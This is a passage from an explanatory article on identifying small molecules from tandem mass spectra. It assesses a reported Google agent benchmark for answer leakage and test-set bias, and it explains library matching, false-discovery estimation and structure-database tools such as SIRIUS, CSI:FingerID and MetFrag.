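Google made three attempts on each spectrum, but attempts on the same spectrum are not independent. If the agent confuses two isomers because their fragments are the same, it will probably confuse them again on the next attempt. Setting n to 300 would therefore make the range too narrow, at about 94% to 98%.

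A common correction divides the number of attempts by a factor that depends on how alike the repeated results are:

effective n = 300 ÷ (1 + 2r)

The correlation r is 0 if the three attempts are unrelated, which makes the effective number 300. If they always give the same result, r is 1 and the effective number is 100, because the second and third attempts add no information. The reports don't give a value for r, so 92% to 99% is the safer range.

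The pattern of failures also affects how a chemist should use the agent. A score of 97% over 300 attempts means nine failures. They could be three compounds that failed every time, or nine compounds that each failed once. In the second case, the chemist could run the agent three times and accept the majority answer. If each run were independently right 97% of the time, the majority would be right 99.7% of the time:

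0.97³ + 3 × 0.97² × 0.03 ≈ 0.997

In the first case, repetition would produce the same wrong answers again. The news reports don't show which pattern Google found.

This uncertainty is too small to cast doubt on the benefit of the skills. Even if Argon or Carbon had been right on 75 of 100 compounds with internet access alone, the upper end of the interval would be about 82%, well below 92%. But 100 compounds are too few to rank the three models when all of them have the skills, because a true difference of one or two points could easily go unnoticed.

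The interval applies only to compounds and spectra like the ones Google selected, so the agent could do worse on other kinds of molecules. It also does not account for the possibility that the agent had access to the answers.

### Whether the agent could look up the answers

A benchmark has leakage if the system can get the answers from somewhere other than the task. A language model may have been trained on them, or it may find them during the test.

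Gemini may have been trained on the test spectra, because anyone can download MoNA's records, according to NIF's *MassBank of North America* (2025), an entry in a registry of research resources. But if Gemini had memorised the spectra and could recall them, it would have done well without any tools. All three models scored under 4% without tools, so memory alone can't explain the 97%.

Leakage during the test is a more serious concern. NetEase reports that the agent's library search covers MoNA and GNPS. The search uses cosine similarity, a score that is 1 when two spectra are identical. If the library included the test recordings, the agent would have compared each spectrum with itself. The top match would have scored at or close to 1, and its record would have contained the compound's name.

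IT之家 describes the internet access in the second condition as restricted, so Google may have blocked some websites, and MoNA would be an obvious one to block. But none of the reports lists any blocked sites or makes clear whether the same restriction applied when the agent had the skills.

Blocking MoNA's website might not have prevented leakage. Bushuiev and colleagues downloaded data from MoNA, MassBank and GNPS in May 2024 to build their benchmark, so copies of many MoNA records exist elsewhere. Whether those copies include the Enamine collection depends on when MoNA received it. An agent could also search a library file saved on its computer. To rule out leakage, Google would have had to remove every spectrum of the test compounds from every library the agent could access.

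What the 97% measures depends on which recordings remained.

| Recordings the agent could search | The agent's task | What 97% would show |
|---|---|---|
| The test recordings themselves | Look up a record | The agent runs the search software reliably |
| Other recordings of the same compounds | Match spectra made under different conditions | The agent does ordinary library matching well |
| No recordings of these compounds | Choose among structures in PubChem | The agent can identify compounds that have no library spectrum |

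The third possibility would be by far the most impressive, since most unidentified spectra have no library match, but it is also the least likely. NetEase notes that the test compounds already have public reference spectra and concludes that the test mainly measures whether the agent can find, identify and verify known molecules. IT之家 similarly refers to accuracy in "retrieval and identification".

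The task is harder without a library match, as an example from Google's announcement shows. NetEase describes how the agent analyzed a negative-ion spectrum with 1,761 peaks, which cleaning reduced to 19. SIRIUS, a program that works out formulas from fragments, gave the candidate formula C20H21ClN6O, with a mass error of −1.5 ppm.

Two fragments gave the best clues. Their masses, at m/z 162.1037 and 232.0283, correspond to the formulas C9H12N3− and C11H7ClN3O−. Together they contain every atom of the molecule except two hydrogens, so the molecule had split in two, and each half had lost a proton to become a negative ion. The heavier fragment then lost hydrogen chloride and isocyanic acid. The loss of isocyanic acid suggested that the molecule had a urea group (a carbonyl group between two nitrogen atoms) at its centre.

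PubChem had 845 structures with that formula. Some explained 14 of the peaks, which made up 97.7% of the total fragment intensity, but had no urea group and so could not plausibly lose isocyanic acid. The agent checked which groups each candidate contained and how they were connected, which left five urea isomers. It then used other fragments to choose the final structure.

The agent could pick the wrong isomer at each of those last choices. A random pick is right 20% of the time among five structures and half the time between two. The remaining fragments may favour one structure, but isomers that differ only in where a group is attached often give nearly the same fragments. If the agent had needed this route for all 100 test compounds, it would probably have made more than three mistakes per 100 attempts.

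The near-identical scores of the three models also suggest that library matching produced most of the correct identifications. Choosing among close isomers requires judgement, and one would expect a larger model to do it better than a lightweight one. A model needs little judgement when a script returns a nearly perfect match with a name attached. The scores might be similar for another reason, for example if a few compounds were impossible for any of the models to resolve.

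Brunck and colleagues attribute the agent's ability to combining "Gemini's chemical reasoning" with established tools. If the library contained the test recordings, the benchmark is a poor test of that reasoning. It would still show that the agent can run the search correctly and recognise the answer, which the models often failed to do with internet access alone.

Argon and Carbon may also have earned some of their 67–75% internet-only scores by finding the test recordings, if they could reach MoNA or a copy of it.

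### Compounds in PubChem and spectra with enough fragments

Google checked that every structure was in PubChem, which guaranteed that a database search could find the answer. Most molecules in Enamine's REAL Database are not in PubChem, which lists somewhat more than 100 million compounds, less than 1% of the number in REAL.

The check was reasonable for a test of known compounds, but because of it, the agent was never given a spectrum for which every listed candidate was wrong. The test therefore can't show how often the agent would notice that the right molecule was missing.

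If a plant extract contained 100 compounds and PubChem listed 60 of them, the agent would identify about 58 at 97% accuracy. For the other 40, the best answer would be a formula, some partial structures and a note that no known candidate fits. If the agent instead named the closest candidate for each of those 40, about 42 of its answers would be wrong. A chemist would need to know how often it does this before relying on its results for such a sample.

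Removing spectra with too few useful fragments also made the test easier. Some molecules break into only a few charged pieces, and a weak signal can hide the smaller ones. The reports don't give Google's minimum or the number of spectra it removed. A minimum of six peaks would have excluded the caffeine spectrum in the earlier example, which had only four after cleaning.

The size of the effect depends on how common such spectra are and how well the agent handles them. If they made up 20% of a laboratory's data and the agent identified half of them, its overall accuracy would be about 88%:

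0.80 × 97% + 0.20 × 50% = 87.6%

Laboratories usually record reference spectra from pure compounds at a concentration high enough to give a clear signal. In a real sample, such as blood or soil, the compound may be present only in traces, and its spectrum may be chimeric, with a second compound's fragments mixed in. The Enamine spectra probably came from pure compounds, in which case the test did not measure how well the agent handles mixtures.

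Google developed the skills and chose the test spectra. The reports don't make clear whether it used other spectra from the Enamine collection while writing and adjusting the skills. If it did, the instructions and settings may suit that collection better than data from another laboratory, even if Google used none of the 100 test spectra during development.

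## Identification by matching recorded spectra

Library matching may have produced most of the agent's correct answers in Google's test. It is the oldest way to identify a compound from its spectrum. *PyCompound* (2026), which presents a software package for the task, describes it as one of the most routinely used methods.

### Scoring the similarity of two spectra

The search software first discards every library spectrum whose precursor m/z is too far from the measured one. *Evaluating the Effects of Acquisition and Search Parameters on Repository-Scale MS/MS Matching* (Keys and Gentry, 2026) allowed a difference of 0.02, the usual recommendation for high-resolution data. At m/z 195 that is about 100 ppm, just narrow enough to exclude ferulic acid when the measured molecule is caffeine.

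Next, the software pairs measured peaks with library peaks that have the same m/z within a tolerance. A measured peak sometimes lies close to two library peaks, and counting it twice would inflate the score. The method in *Spec2Vec* therefore uses each peak in at most one pair.

The software then scores the pairs. The most common score is cosine similarity, according to *Good practices and recommendations for using and benchmarking computational metabolomics metabolite annotation* (2022):

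cosine = Σ(q × l) ÷ [√(Σq²) × √(Σl²)]

Here q is the weight of a peak in the measured spectrum and l is the weight of its partner in the library spectrum. The numerator adds up the products for paired peaks only. The denominator includes every peak in both spectra, so unpaired peaks lower the score. The score is 1 if the spectra have the same peaks in the same proportions, and 0 if they have no peaks in common.

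The weight is often the square root of the intensity, which keeps one tall peak from dominating. *A Time-Gated Raman Spectroscopy and Mass Spectrometry Comparative Chemical Analysis of Plasticizers* (2026) uses this weighting.

The table applies it to the caffeine spectrum from the earlier example, with invented intensities. The library spectrum comes from a lower collision energy, so more of the precursor survives. It also has a noise peak at m/z 160.3 and lacks the smallest fragment.

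| m/z | Measured intensity | q | Library intensity | l | q × l |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 195.088 | 36 | 6 | 100 | 10 | 60 |
| 160.3 | none | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 138.066 | 100 | 10 | 64 | 8 | 80 |
| 110.071 | 16 | 4 | 9 | 3 | 12 |
| 83.061 | 4 | 2 | none | 0 | 0 |

The products add up to 152. The squared weights add up to 156 for the measured spectrum and 174 for the library spectrum:

152 ÷ (√156 × √174) ≈ 0.92

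The same two spectra score 0.79 when the raw intensities are used as weights. A laboratory that accepts matches above 0.85 would then reject caffeine, which it would have accepted under the other weighting, so a cosine score means little unless the report also gives the weighting.

Other scores include the entropy score, which merges the two spectra and measures how much more widely the intensity is spread in the merged spectrum than in the originals. If the two spectra have the same peaks in the same proportions, merging them adds no spread.

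### Modified cosine for related compounds

An ordinary search can't help if the library lacks the compound, but the library may contain a close relative. Suppose it has theophylline but not caffeine. The precursor filter would discard theophylline because it is 14.0157 lighter, the mass of one carbon and two hydrogen atoms. Removing the filter wouldn't help, because the main fragments differ by the same amount:

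| Caffeine | Theophylline | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| 195.0877 | 181.0720 | 14.0157 |
| 138.0662 | 124.0505 | 14.0157 |
| 110.0713 | 96.0556 | 14.0157 |

Modified cosine uses the same formula but also pairs peaks separated by the mass difference between the two precursors. All three rows above then count as pairs, and the score is high if the intensities are similar.

Theobromine shows why the method needs both options. It is also 14.0157 lighter than caffeine, but its first fragment has the same m/z as caffeine's, so the peaks at 138.0662 and 110.0713 match without a shift. A chemist can use this pattern to work out which part of the molecule has changed.

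The method works best when the molecules differ in one place. If one has an extra methyl group at one end and an extra oxygen atom at the other, the precursors differ by about 30.01. A fragment that contains the extra methyl group but not the extra oxygen differs by 14.02, so it matches neither directly nor after the shift.

Two differences are less of a problem if only one changes the mass. *SIMILE enables alignment of tandem mass spectra with statistical significance* (2022) compares two bile acids that differ by one extra hydroxyl group and the position of another. Modified cosine paired seven peaks, including the two strongest, and gave a score of 0.84. SIMILE, a method designed for molecules with several differences, gave a score of only 0.22.

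A high modified cosine suggests that two molecules have related structures, but not that they are the same molecule. The chemist still has to work out which atoms account for the mass difference and where in the structure the change lies, as Bittremieux and colleagues did for their carnitine compound.

### What the libraries contain

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publicised the latest edition of its library, NIST26, on 9 June 2026, although distributors had it by mid-May. Its tandem (MS/MS) library now covers 68,635 compounds, 17,000 (a third) more than in 2023. A separate library covers 382,180 compounds measured by electron ionisation, a method for substances that vaporise easily. Those are not MS/MS spectra, so the comparison below excludes them.

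| Library | Compounds | Spectra | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST26 tandem | 68,635 | 3.2 million | Sold by distributors |
| METLIN | about 935,000 | about 3 million | Restricts bulk downloads |
| MassBank | 18,529 | 119,845 | Open |
| MoNA | no current count | 144,591 (July 2024) | Open |
| GNPS | no current count | about 2.6 million | Open |

The figures for METLIN and GNPS come from *De Novo Structure Prediction from Tandem Mass Spectra*, a 2026 review. The MassBank totals come from Neumann, Meier and colleagues (2025), in *MassBank*, and about 82% of those spectra are MS/MS spectra. The MoNA figure comes from *A Two-Layer Structural Key Framework for Linking Compound Identifiers and MS/MS Evidence* and counts the liquid chromatography spectra obtained from MoNA's public exports. Adding the rows would count many spectra twice, because GNPS includes spectra from MassBank and MoNA.

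NIST and METLIN have similar numbers of spectra, but NIST has about 47 per compound and METLIN about three. METLIN is therefore more likely to contain a given compound, while NIST is more likely to have a spectrum of it recorded under conditions close to the chemist's.

Fewer than one in 1,400 of PubChem's 100 million or more entries has a spectrum in NIST's tandem library, even if PubChem lists every compound in that library. For METLIN, the share is below 1%. A search of either library therefore cannot return most of the structures in PubChem. These shares understate how useful the libraries are, because many PubChem compounds will never turn up in a blood or soil sample.

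Some of the gaps in spectral libraries are in well-studied families of compounds. *From Single Injection to Dual Insights* (2026) describes a new library of 45 steroids, a family that includes hormones, medicines and doping agents. For six of these steroids, the public libraries MoNA, MassBank's European site and GNPS had no spectra from ordinary collisions with gas.

### Why a search misses a compound that is in the library

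Keys and Gentry measured how much the recording conditions matter. They recorded spectra of 40 common metabolites from ten chemical classes, each at seven collision energies from 10% to 70% on the instrument's normalised scale. They then searched for each spectrum in public data from other laboratories.

For every compound, the spectra recorded at 10% and 70% collision energy had a similarity score below 0.7, the default cutoff on GNPS. The software would therefore treat two recordings of the same pure substance as different compounds. Spectra recorded at 40% or above generally resembled one another. For most compounds, searching with the 40% spectrum alone returned at least three quarters of the files found by searching with the spectra from all energies.

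The best energy still depended on the molecule. Tyrosine, an amino acid, matched 78,900 files in total. The spectrum recorded at 40% energy matched only 5.5% of them, and the one recorded at 60% energy matched 60.4%.

The type of instrument seems to matter less. Keys and Gentry cite earlier work in which searches gave similar results for the two main kinds of high-resolution instrument, the Orbitrap and the quadrupole time-of-flight. Concentration had little effect at 100 nanomolar and above, where spectra of the same compound scored over 0.98 against each other.

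The required number of paired peaks can make a much larger difference, as these counts of matching files show:

| Compound | At least six peaks, cosine 0.70 | At least four peaks, cosine 0.80 |
|---|---|---|
| Tyrosine | 171 | 78,900 |
| Butyrylcarnitine | 0 | 25,994 |
| Glutamic acid | 0 | 1,701 |
| Cholic acid | 45,618 | 29,132 |

Small molecules such as the first three break into only a few fragments, so requiring six matching peaks excludes nearly all their matches. Cholic acid, a bile acid, produces many fragments and does better with the six-peak requirement and the lower cosine threshold.

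A search can also fail at the precursor filter. The sugar N-acetylglucosamine usually loses water before the instrument selects an ion, so the intact protonated molecule, [M+H]+, rarely appears. A chemist who searches only for that ion will miss most of the sugar's signals.

Libraries also contain more positive-ion than negative-ion data. NIST26 has 60,178 protonated precursors and 26,100 deprotonated ones. In the food toxicant project, organic contaminants had the lowest rate of correct annotation, at 56.6%. *Creation of an Open-Access High-Resolution Tandem Mass Spectral Library* attributes this to the many contaminants that ionise better in negative mode and are therefore probably under-represented in positive-mode libraries.

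### Wrong matches and how often they occur

The wrong compound can score highly, most often because it is an isomer of the right one. *Synthesis-driven reverse metabolomics reveals 3-hydroxy N-acyl amides as gut microbial molecules* (2026) compared newly made compounds with the GNPS library to find such ambiguities. It found 62 matches with a cosine of at least 0.7 and three or more paired peaks. Eight of these were between structural isomers, such as a compound containing threonine and one containing homoserine.

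In another 24 matches, different molecules had produced the same ion. For example, a molecule with a hydroxyl group can lose water and leave the same ion as a related molecule with a double bond. No scoring method can tell these molecules apart, because the instrument broke the same ion both times. The search targeted ambiguous cases, so these counts are not an error rate.

Researchers estimate the error rate using decoys, artificial spectra that resemble real ones but belong to no real compound. Any match to a decoy must be due to chance. If 1,000 matches to a real library and 10 matches to an equally large decoy library pass the same cutoff, about 10 of the 1,000 are probably chance matches too. The estimated false discovery rate, the share of accepted matches that are wrong, is then 1%.

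Realistic decoy spectra are hard to make because random peaks don't resemble the fragments of a real molecule. In *Significance estimation for large scale metabolomics annotations by spectral matching*, Scheubert, Hufsky and colleagues (2017) started from a fragmentation tree, a diagram showing which fragment comes from which and what is lost at each step. They made a different fragment the starting point but kept the losses, so the fragments had new masses and the pattern of losses remained plausible.

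They applied the method to 70 public datasets and looked for the cutoff that gave a false discovery rate of 1% in each. The GNPS defaults, a cosine of 0.7 and six paired peaks, were too strict for 82% of the datasets and too lenient for 13%. A cosine of 0.50 to 0.60 was usually enough with eight paired peaks, but matches with only two usually needed 0.85 to 0.95.

GNPS users had also rated matches made at a cosine of 0.7. They judged 91% correct, 1% incorrect, and 4% either correct or possibly isomers. The remaining 4% had too little information to decide.

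Scheubert and colleagues tested the decoy method on spectra of known compounds and found that when the true error rate was below 5%, the method's estimate was close to zero. If the library lacks the right compound but contains a similar isomer, the isomer gets a high score that a decoy almost never reaches. The method therefore estimates errors from chance resemblance well but misses many of those caused by isomers.

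Keys and Gentry used the same kind of decoy to test searches of whole public repositories. The table gives the cosine needed to keep a search within each error rate.

| Minimum paired peaks | Below 5% false | About 1% false or less |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Above 0.85 | 0.9 or higher |
| 4 | Above 0.75 | About 0.9 or higher |
| 6 | Any value from 0.7 | Any value from 0.7 |

With two paired peaks, the rate stayed below 5% only when the cosine was above 0.9. The caffeine match above has three pairs and a score of 0.92, so it would pass at 1%, although isocaffeine might pass too.

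These thresholds are useful guides, but they come from a small sample. Forty compounds at seven energies give about 280 spectra, so a rate below 1% means at most two or three decoys matched. The measured spectra also came from pure standards. That may explain why six peaks and a cosine of 0.7 were always enough here, while Scheubert and colleagues found the same settings too lenient for some datasets from real samples.

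### matchms, MASST and StructureMASST

Chemists can run these comparisons with matchms, a free Python package that cleans spectra and calculates both cosine and modified cosine. *Practical Workflow for Building Local Mass Spectral Libraries for Untargeted Metabolomics* (2026) describes a laboratory that used it to check spectra of its own standards against GNPS and MoNA. The laboratory gave priority to matches scoring above 0.85 and then reviewed them by hand, but warns that the right cutoff depends on the data.

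MASST, the Mass Spectrometry Search Tool, takes one spectrum and searches public data for samples in which other laboratories have recorded a similar one, even if nobody has identified the compound. A chemist might learn that an unknown signal occurs only in soil bacteria, which narrows the possibilities before its structure is known.

*microbeMASST* (2024) describes a version of MASST for microbial samples and reports that the original relied on a precomputed network of about 110 million spectra. The newer version indexes spectra by precursor mass and intensity and compares only those likely to score well. The paper's preprint, *A Taxonomically-informed Mass Spectrometry Search Tool for Microbial Metabolomics Data*, reports a search of more than 10,000 spectra in about two hours.

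The preprint gives default settings of a 0.7 cosine and three paired peaks. By Keys and Gentry's estimates, these settings produce more than 5% false matches. Standard MASST searches don't report a false discovery rate, so users who keep the defaults won't see how many matches are likely to be false.

StructureMASST, which appeared in April 2026, lets users search by a compound's name, its structure written as text, or part of a structure. It retrieves the available reference spectra and searches the public data with all of them. This reduces the collision-energy problem, because a sample that doesn't match one reference spectrum may still match another.

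The tool draws on 1.56 million reference spectra and more than 1.2 billion precomputed matches, according to The Analytical Scientist's *Mass Spec Roundup* (2026). It links the matches to information about each sample, such as the organism, tissue or disease. UC San Diego's *From Molecules to Meaning* reports that a search for caffeine returned more than 6,000 files, from coffee plants, human blood, milk and microbial cultures.

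StructureMASST searches the raw data and ignores the names the original laboratories assigned. It can therefore find a molecule that the people who recorded the sample didn't know was there, as BOKU University's *Online tool enables global search for previously unidentified molecules* (2026) explains. It also flags errors in public libraries, where one mislabelled reference spectrum could otherwise put the same wrong name on thousands of samples.

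StructureMASST needs a structure to search for, so a chemist can use it to check a proposed answer but can't start with it when the spectrum is unidentified. If an agent identifies a signal in human blood as a compound that appears in public data only from marine bacteria, the chemist has a reason to look again at the isomers.

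## SIRIUS, CSI:FingerID and MetFrag: searching databases of structures

Most compounds in PubChem have no recorded spectrum, so to identify one, software has to predict from its structure alone whether it could have produced the measured peaks. CSI:FingerID predicts structural features from the spectrum and searches for structures that have them. MetFrag calculates how each structure could break and matches the fragments to the peaks. Both programs rank a list of candidates, which is much shorter if a program such as SIRIUS has already determined the formula.

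### How SIRIUS finds the formula

SIRIUS, developed at Friedrich Schiller University Jena in Germany, first lists every formula that fits the precursor's mass. In the earlier caffeine example, a tolerance of 10 ppm left C8H10N4O2 and C7H14O6. The list grows quickly if the molecule is heavier or might contain other elements.

The isotope pattern helps to choose between them. About 1% of carbon atoms are carbon-13, which is one mass unit heavier than ordinary carbon, so the precursor has a smaller companion peak one unit higher. That peak should be about 10% as tall as the main one for caffeine and about 8% for C7H14O6, a difference too small for some instruments to detect. Other elements are easier to recognise. A chlorine atom, for example, adds a peak two units higher and about a third as tall. The instrument records these peaks in a scan of the intact ions, so an MS/MS peak list alone does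 not contain them.

The fragments usually provide stronger evidence. For each possible formula, SIRIUS builds a fragmentation tree, in which every fragment must consist of atoms that were present in the fragment it came from. Suppose the caffeine spectrum also has a weak peak at m/z 123.0429. The tree for C8H10N4O2, with calculated masses, would then be:

- C8H11N4O2+ (195.0877), the precursor
  - C6H8N3O+ (138.0662), after losing methyl isocyanate (CH3NCO)
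    - C5H8N3+ (110.0713), after losing carbon monoxide (CO)
      - C4H7N2+ (83.0604), after losing hydrogen cyanide (HCN)
    - C5H5N3O+ (123.0427), after losing a methyl group (CH3)

The new peak could also be C7H7O2+, which is about 9 ppm away. That ion has more carbon atoms than the fragment at 138.0662, so it could only have come directly from the precursor, by losing CH4N4. Few molecules lose four nitrogen atoms with only one carbon. C5H5N3O+ is less than 2 ppm away, and the fragment at 138.0662 could form it by losing just a methyl group. SIRIUS gives higher scores to small errors and common losses, so it would choose C5H5N3O+.

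The tree for C7H14O6 gets a much lower score because it has to leave out the peaks at 138.0659 and 83.0606. According to *UmetaFlow*, a paper on an analysis workflow built around SIRIUS, the final formula score combines the isotope pattern with the mass errors and intensities of the fragments.

SIRIUS can build formulas from atoms without consulting a database, so it also works for molecules that nobody has described. For molecules heavier than about 500 daltons, which have many possible formulas, an add-on called ZODIAC uses the other compounds in the sample as further evidence. *Advances in decomposing complex metabolite mixtures* reports that this approach improves the results for large molecules.

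A fragmentation tree contains formulas but no structures. Isocaffeine would give the same tree as caffeine, so a chemist who has the right formula still has to choose among its isomers.

### How CSI:FingerID predicts structural features

A molecular fingerprint is a list of structural features, each marked as present or absent. One feature might be a methyl group on a nitrogen atom, and another a ring of six carbon atoms. The version of CSI:FingerID tested in *MESSAR* predicted 1,483 such features.

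The program has a separate machine-learning model for each feature. The developers train each model on spectra of known compounds, so that it learns which patterns of peaks and losses accompany its feature. Given the peaks and fragmentation tree of a new spectrum, the model returns the probability that the feature is present. The software can read the features of each candidate directly from its structure, so it doesn't have to predict them.

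The table shows the comparison for two isomers, caffeine and enprofylline, with invented probabilities and only four features.

| Feature | Predicted probability | Caffeine | Enprofylline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methyl group on a nitrogen atom | 0.95 | Present | Absent |
| Carbonyl group next to a nitrogen atom | 0.90 | Present | Present |
| Propyl group | 0.10 | Absent | Present |
| Hydrogen atom on a nitrogen atom | 0.20 | Absent | Present |

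A simple score multiplies the probabilities of each candidate's features, using one minus the probability where a feature is absent:

Caffeine: 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.90 × 0.80 ≈ 0.62

Enprofylline: 0.05 × 0.90 × 0.10 × 0.20 ≈ 0.001

CSI:FingerID's own scoring is more elaborate, but it also rewards candidates whose features agree with the predictions.

The individual predictions don't have to be very accurate. Bright Giant, which develops SIRIUS with the university, writes in *The conceptual leap of SIRIUS structure annotation* that Curry and Rumelhart predicted substructures from spectra more than 30 years ago but did not see that many weak predictions could together identify a molecule. Suppose two candidates differ in 100 features, and the software predicts each one correctly 60% of the time. If the errors were independent, the right candidate would match most of the predictions about 97% of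 the time. Real errors are not independent, so the benefit is smaller, especially for close isomers such as caffeine and isocaffeine, which have the same answer for all four features in the table.

### What COSMIC adds

CSI:FingerID ranks some candidate first even when the right structure is missing from the database. A chemist who submits 1,000 spectra may get 1,000 answers and needs to know which ones to trust. The ranking scores are a poor guide because they are comparable only between candidates for the same spectrum.

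*High-confidence structural annotation of metabolites absent from spectral libraries* (Hoffmann, Nothias and colleagues, 2021) measured this problem and introduced COSMIC, a confidence score for CSI:FingerID's answers. The researchers used 123 spectra of known compounds to calculate how often a correct answer scored higher than a wrong one. With the scores from MetFrag, CSI:FingerID and two other programs, this happened in 40–55% of comparisons, about the rate expected by chance. With COSMIC, it happened in 82%.

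COSMIC examines only the structure that CSI:FingerID ranks first and does not change the ranking. It compares that structure's score with the scores of PubChem candidates for the same spectrum to estimate how easily such a high score could arise by chance. A machine-learning model then combines this estimate with other evidence, such as the number of candidates and the gap between the top two scores. The team decided in advance whether each piece of evidence should raise or lower confidence in the structure, so the model could not learn from a quirk in the data that a better match was a bad sign.

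Given the formula and a database of 391,855 biomolecules, COSMIC could pick out 57 correct answers from the 123 spectra while keeping the share of wrong ones below 10%. In a larger test, 142 of the 151 highest-confidence answers were correct. All nine wrong answers closely resembled the true structures, and for seven of them the true structure was not in the database. COSMIC therefore reduces, but cannot remove, the risk of reporting isocaffeine when caffeine is missing from the database.

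COSMIC's scores run from 0 to 1 but are not probabilities. Hoffmann and colleagues used a cutoff of 0.64, which gave roughly 10% wrong answers in their tests. They warn that the error rate on other data could be higher or lower.

They also compared COSMIC with library search on 3,013 compounds, after adding artificial noise to the spectra. At a 5% error rate and one collision energy, COSMIC gave 1,415 correct answers and library search gave 52. The library contained 2,192 of the compounds, but wrong matches with high scores pushed the error rate above 5% almost immediately. A laboratory that checked the matches by hand could recover many of the correct ones.

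The confidence score also makes it practical to search for molecules that aren't in any database. The team used a computer to combine bile acid cores with amino acids and other groups, creating 28,630 possible structures, then searched for them in data from mouse faeces. They examined the 12 highest-scoring structures that weren't in PubChem. One was wrong, but the fragments supported the other 11, and the team confirmed two of those by making the compounds and measuring them. This worked because the chemists had a good idea of what kind of molecule to look for.

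### How MetFrag breaks candidates apart

MetFrag calculates fragments without training spectra. *In silico fragmentation for computer assisted identification of metabolite mass spectra* (Wolf, Schmidt and colleagues, 2010) introduced the program, and *MetFrag relaunched* (Ruttkies, Schymanski and colleagues, 2016) describes the version discussed here. MetFrag retrieves candidates from PubChem or another database by mass or formula. It breaks each candidate's bonds one after another, calculates the masses of the resulting pieces and compares them with the measured peaks.

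Cutting two bonds in caffeine's six-membered ring produces the piece at m/z 138.0662. The same two cuts in enprofylline produce a piece at m/z 152.0818, which does not appear in the spectrum.

The candidate's score is a sum over all the peaks that match a calculated piece:

fragment score = Σ [(relative mass)^1.84 × (relative intensity)^0.59 ÷ (energy of the broken bonds)^0.47]

Heavier pieces count for more because they reveal more of the structure, and taller peaks because they are less likely to be noise. Dividing by the bond energy lowers the contribution of pieces that are hard to produce. With the caffeine intensities used earlier, explaining the peak at 138 would contribute about 17 times as much as explaining the one at 83, before dividing by the bond energies. Finally, MetFrag divides every candidate's score by the highest score, so the best candidate gets 1.

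Atoms in a molecule can move to new positions before a fragment breaks off, and cutting bonds in the original structure may never produce that fragment. *Computational mass spectrometry for small molecules* explains that developers have to add such rearrangements one by one and usually add only the most important ones. In the 2016 CASMI contest, bond-breaking programs did poorly on monobenzyl phthalate for this reason, although its main peak comes from a well-known rearrangement.

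The size of the database also affects the ranking. On 102 compounds, the original MetFrag gave the right structure a median rank of 8 when it searched a 2006 version of PubChem, with an average of 338 candidates per compound. With the 2009 version, the average was 2,508 candidates and the median rank worsened to 31.5.

### How literature counts favour well-known compounds

Ruttkies and colleagues raised MetFrag's accuracy by adding information that does not come from the fragments. They counted the patents and scientific articles that mention each candidate, on the reasoning that a widely used substance is more likely to turn up in a sample. They also compared the measured retention time with the one expected for each candidate. The final score is a weighted sum:

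final score = w₁ × fragment score + w₂ × retention score + w₃ × literature score

The test used 473 spectra of environmental compounds, mainly drugs, pesticides and their breakdown products. For each spectrum, MetFrag was given the correct formula and searched PubChem.

| Information used | Correct structure ranked first |
|---|---|
| Fragments | 30 of 473 (6%) |
| Retention time | 10 of 473 (2%) |
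| Literature counts | 311 of 473 (66%) |
| Fragments and literature counts | 322 of 473 (68%) |
| All three, with the best weights | 336 of 473 (71%) |

Literature counts alone correctly identified about ten times as many compounds as fragments alone, and adding the fragments identified only 11 more. The team chose the weights that worked best on the same 473 spectra, so the 71% is probably slightly too high. On three other datasets, each with its own best weights, the figure was 63–82%.

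Literature counts can also override good evidence from the spectrum. Suppose a sample contains isocaffeine, which gets a fragment score of 1.0, while caffeine gets 0.8. Caffeine has by far the larger literature, so its literature score is 1 and isocaffeine's is close to 0. With weights of 0.5 for the fragments and 0.3 for the literature, close to those the team suggests, caffeine wins:

Caffeine: 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.70

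Isocaffeine: 0.5 × 1.0 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.50

Several of CSI:FingerID's developers criticized this practice in a parody, *MAD HATTER Correctly Annotates 98% of Small Molecule Tandem Mass Spectra* (Hoffmann, Kretschmer and colleagues, 2023). Their program combined CSI:FingerID's scores with absurd facts from PubChem, such as the number of words starting with "u" in a compound's description. When given the molecular formula, it identified 97.6% of 127 spectra.

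They deliberately tested the program on its training data, which accounts for part of that result. But a smaller version, trained on separate compounds, still reached 76.4%, and 72.4% without any fragments. CSI:FingerID alone reached 49.6%. The absurd facts worked because well-known compounds have longer and more complete PubChem entries, and laboratories mostly choose well-known compounds for reference spectra.

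According to the parody, a program that relies on literature counts in this way would almost never report most of the compounds in PubChem. For example, of the 8,384 PubChem compounds with the formula C17H21NO4, cocaine has by far the most citations, and more than 8,100 have none. In the parody's own test, its program misidentified ethyl 4-dimethylaminobenzoate as ecstasy.

These objections do not apply to retention time, which comes from the sample. Literature counts are also reasonable in some work, such as screening river water for common pesticides. But they are a poor guide to unfamiliar natural products, and a program's high score on well-known reference compounds is weak evidence of how well it will identify such products.

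### Results from the CASMI contests and later tests

The Critical Assessment of Small Molecule Identification (CASMI) is a contest in which teams identify spectra before the organisers release the answers. The first contest, in 2012, drew only six entries for identifying structures by liquid chromatography and mass spectrometry, three of them from the organisers' side (Schymanski and Neumann, 2013, *CASMI*).

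*Critical Assessment of Small Molecule Identification 2016* (Schymanski, Ruttkies and colleagues, 2017) describes a much larger contest, with 208 spectra. Each came with a list of ChemSpider structures whose masses were within 5 ppm of the correct structure's mass. The lists could include several formulas, and the teams did not know which was correct. But the spectra were cleaner than usual, because the organisers used the known formulas to remove peaks that did not fit.

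CSI:FingerID ranked the right structure first for 70 spectra, more than any other entry in the category that allowed only fragment information. Its team submitted answers only for the 127 positive-ion spectra because it had too little negative-ion data for training. MetFrag, which the organisers ran after the contest, ranked the right structure first for 24 of the contest's 208 spectra.

Choosing structures by literature count was right for 143 of 208, much better than either program. Even choosing the structure with the lowest ChemSpider number, usually the one added earliest, was right for 113. These results support the parody's point about reference compounds.

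The table compares these results with other tests. It leaves out results that depend on literature counts.

| Program and test | Spectra | Database searched | Formula given | Correct structure ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetFrag, 2016 paper | 473 | PubChem | Yes | 6% |
| MetFrag, CASMI 2016 | 208 | ChemSpider | No | 12% |
| CSI:FingerID, CASMI 2016 | 127 | ChemSpider | No | 55% |
| Same, without the contest compounds in training | 127 | ChemSpider | No | 28% |
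| CSI:FingerID, CASMI 2017 | 198 | Not named | No | 33% |
| Dührkop's entry, CASMI 2022 | 222 | Not named | No | 26% |
| CSI:FingerID, 2023 parody | 127 | PubChem | Yes | 50% |

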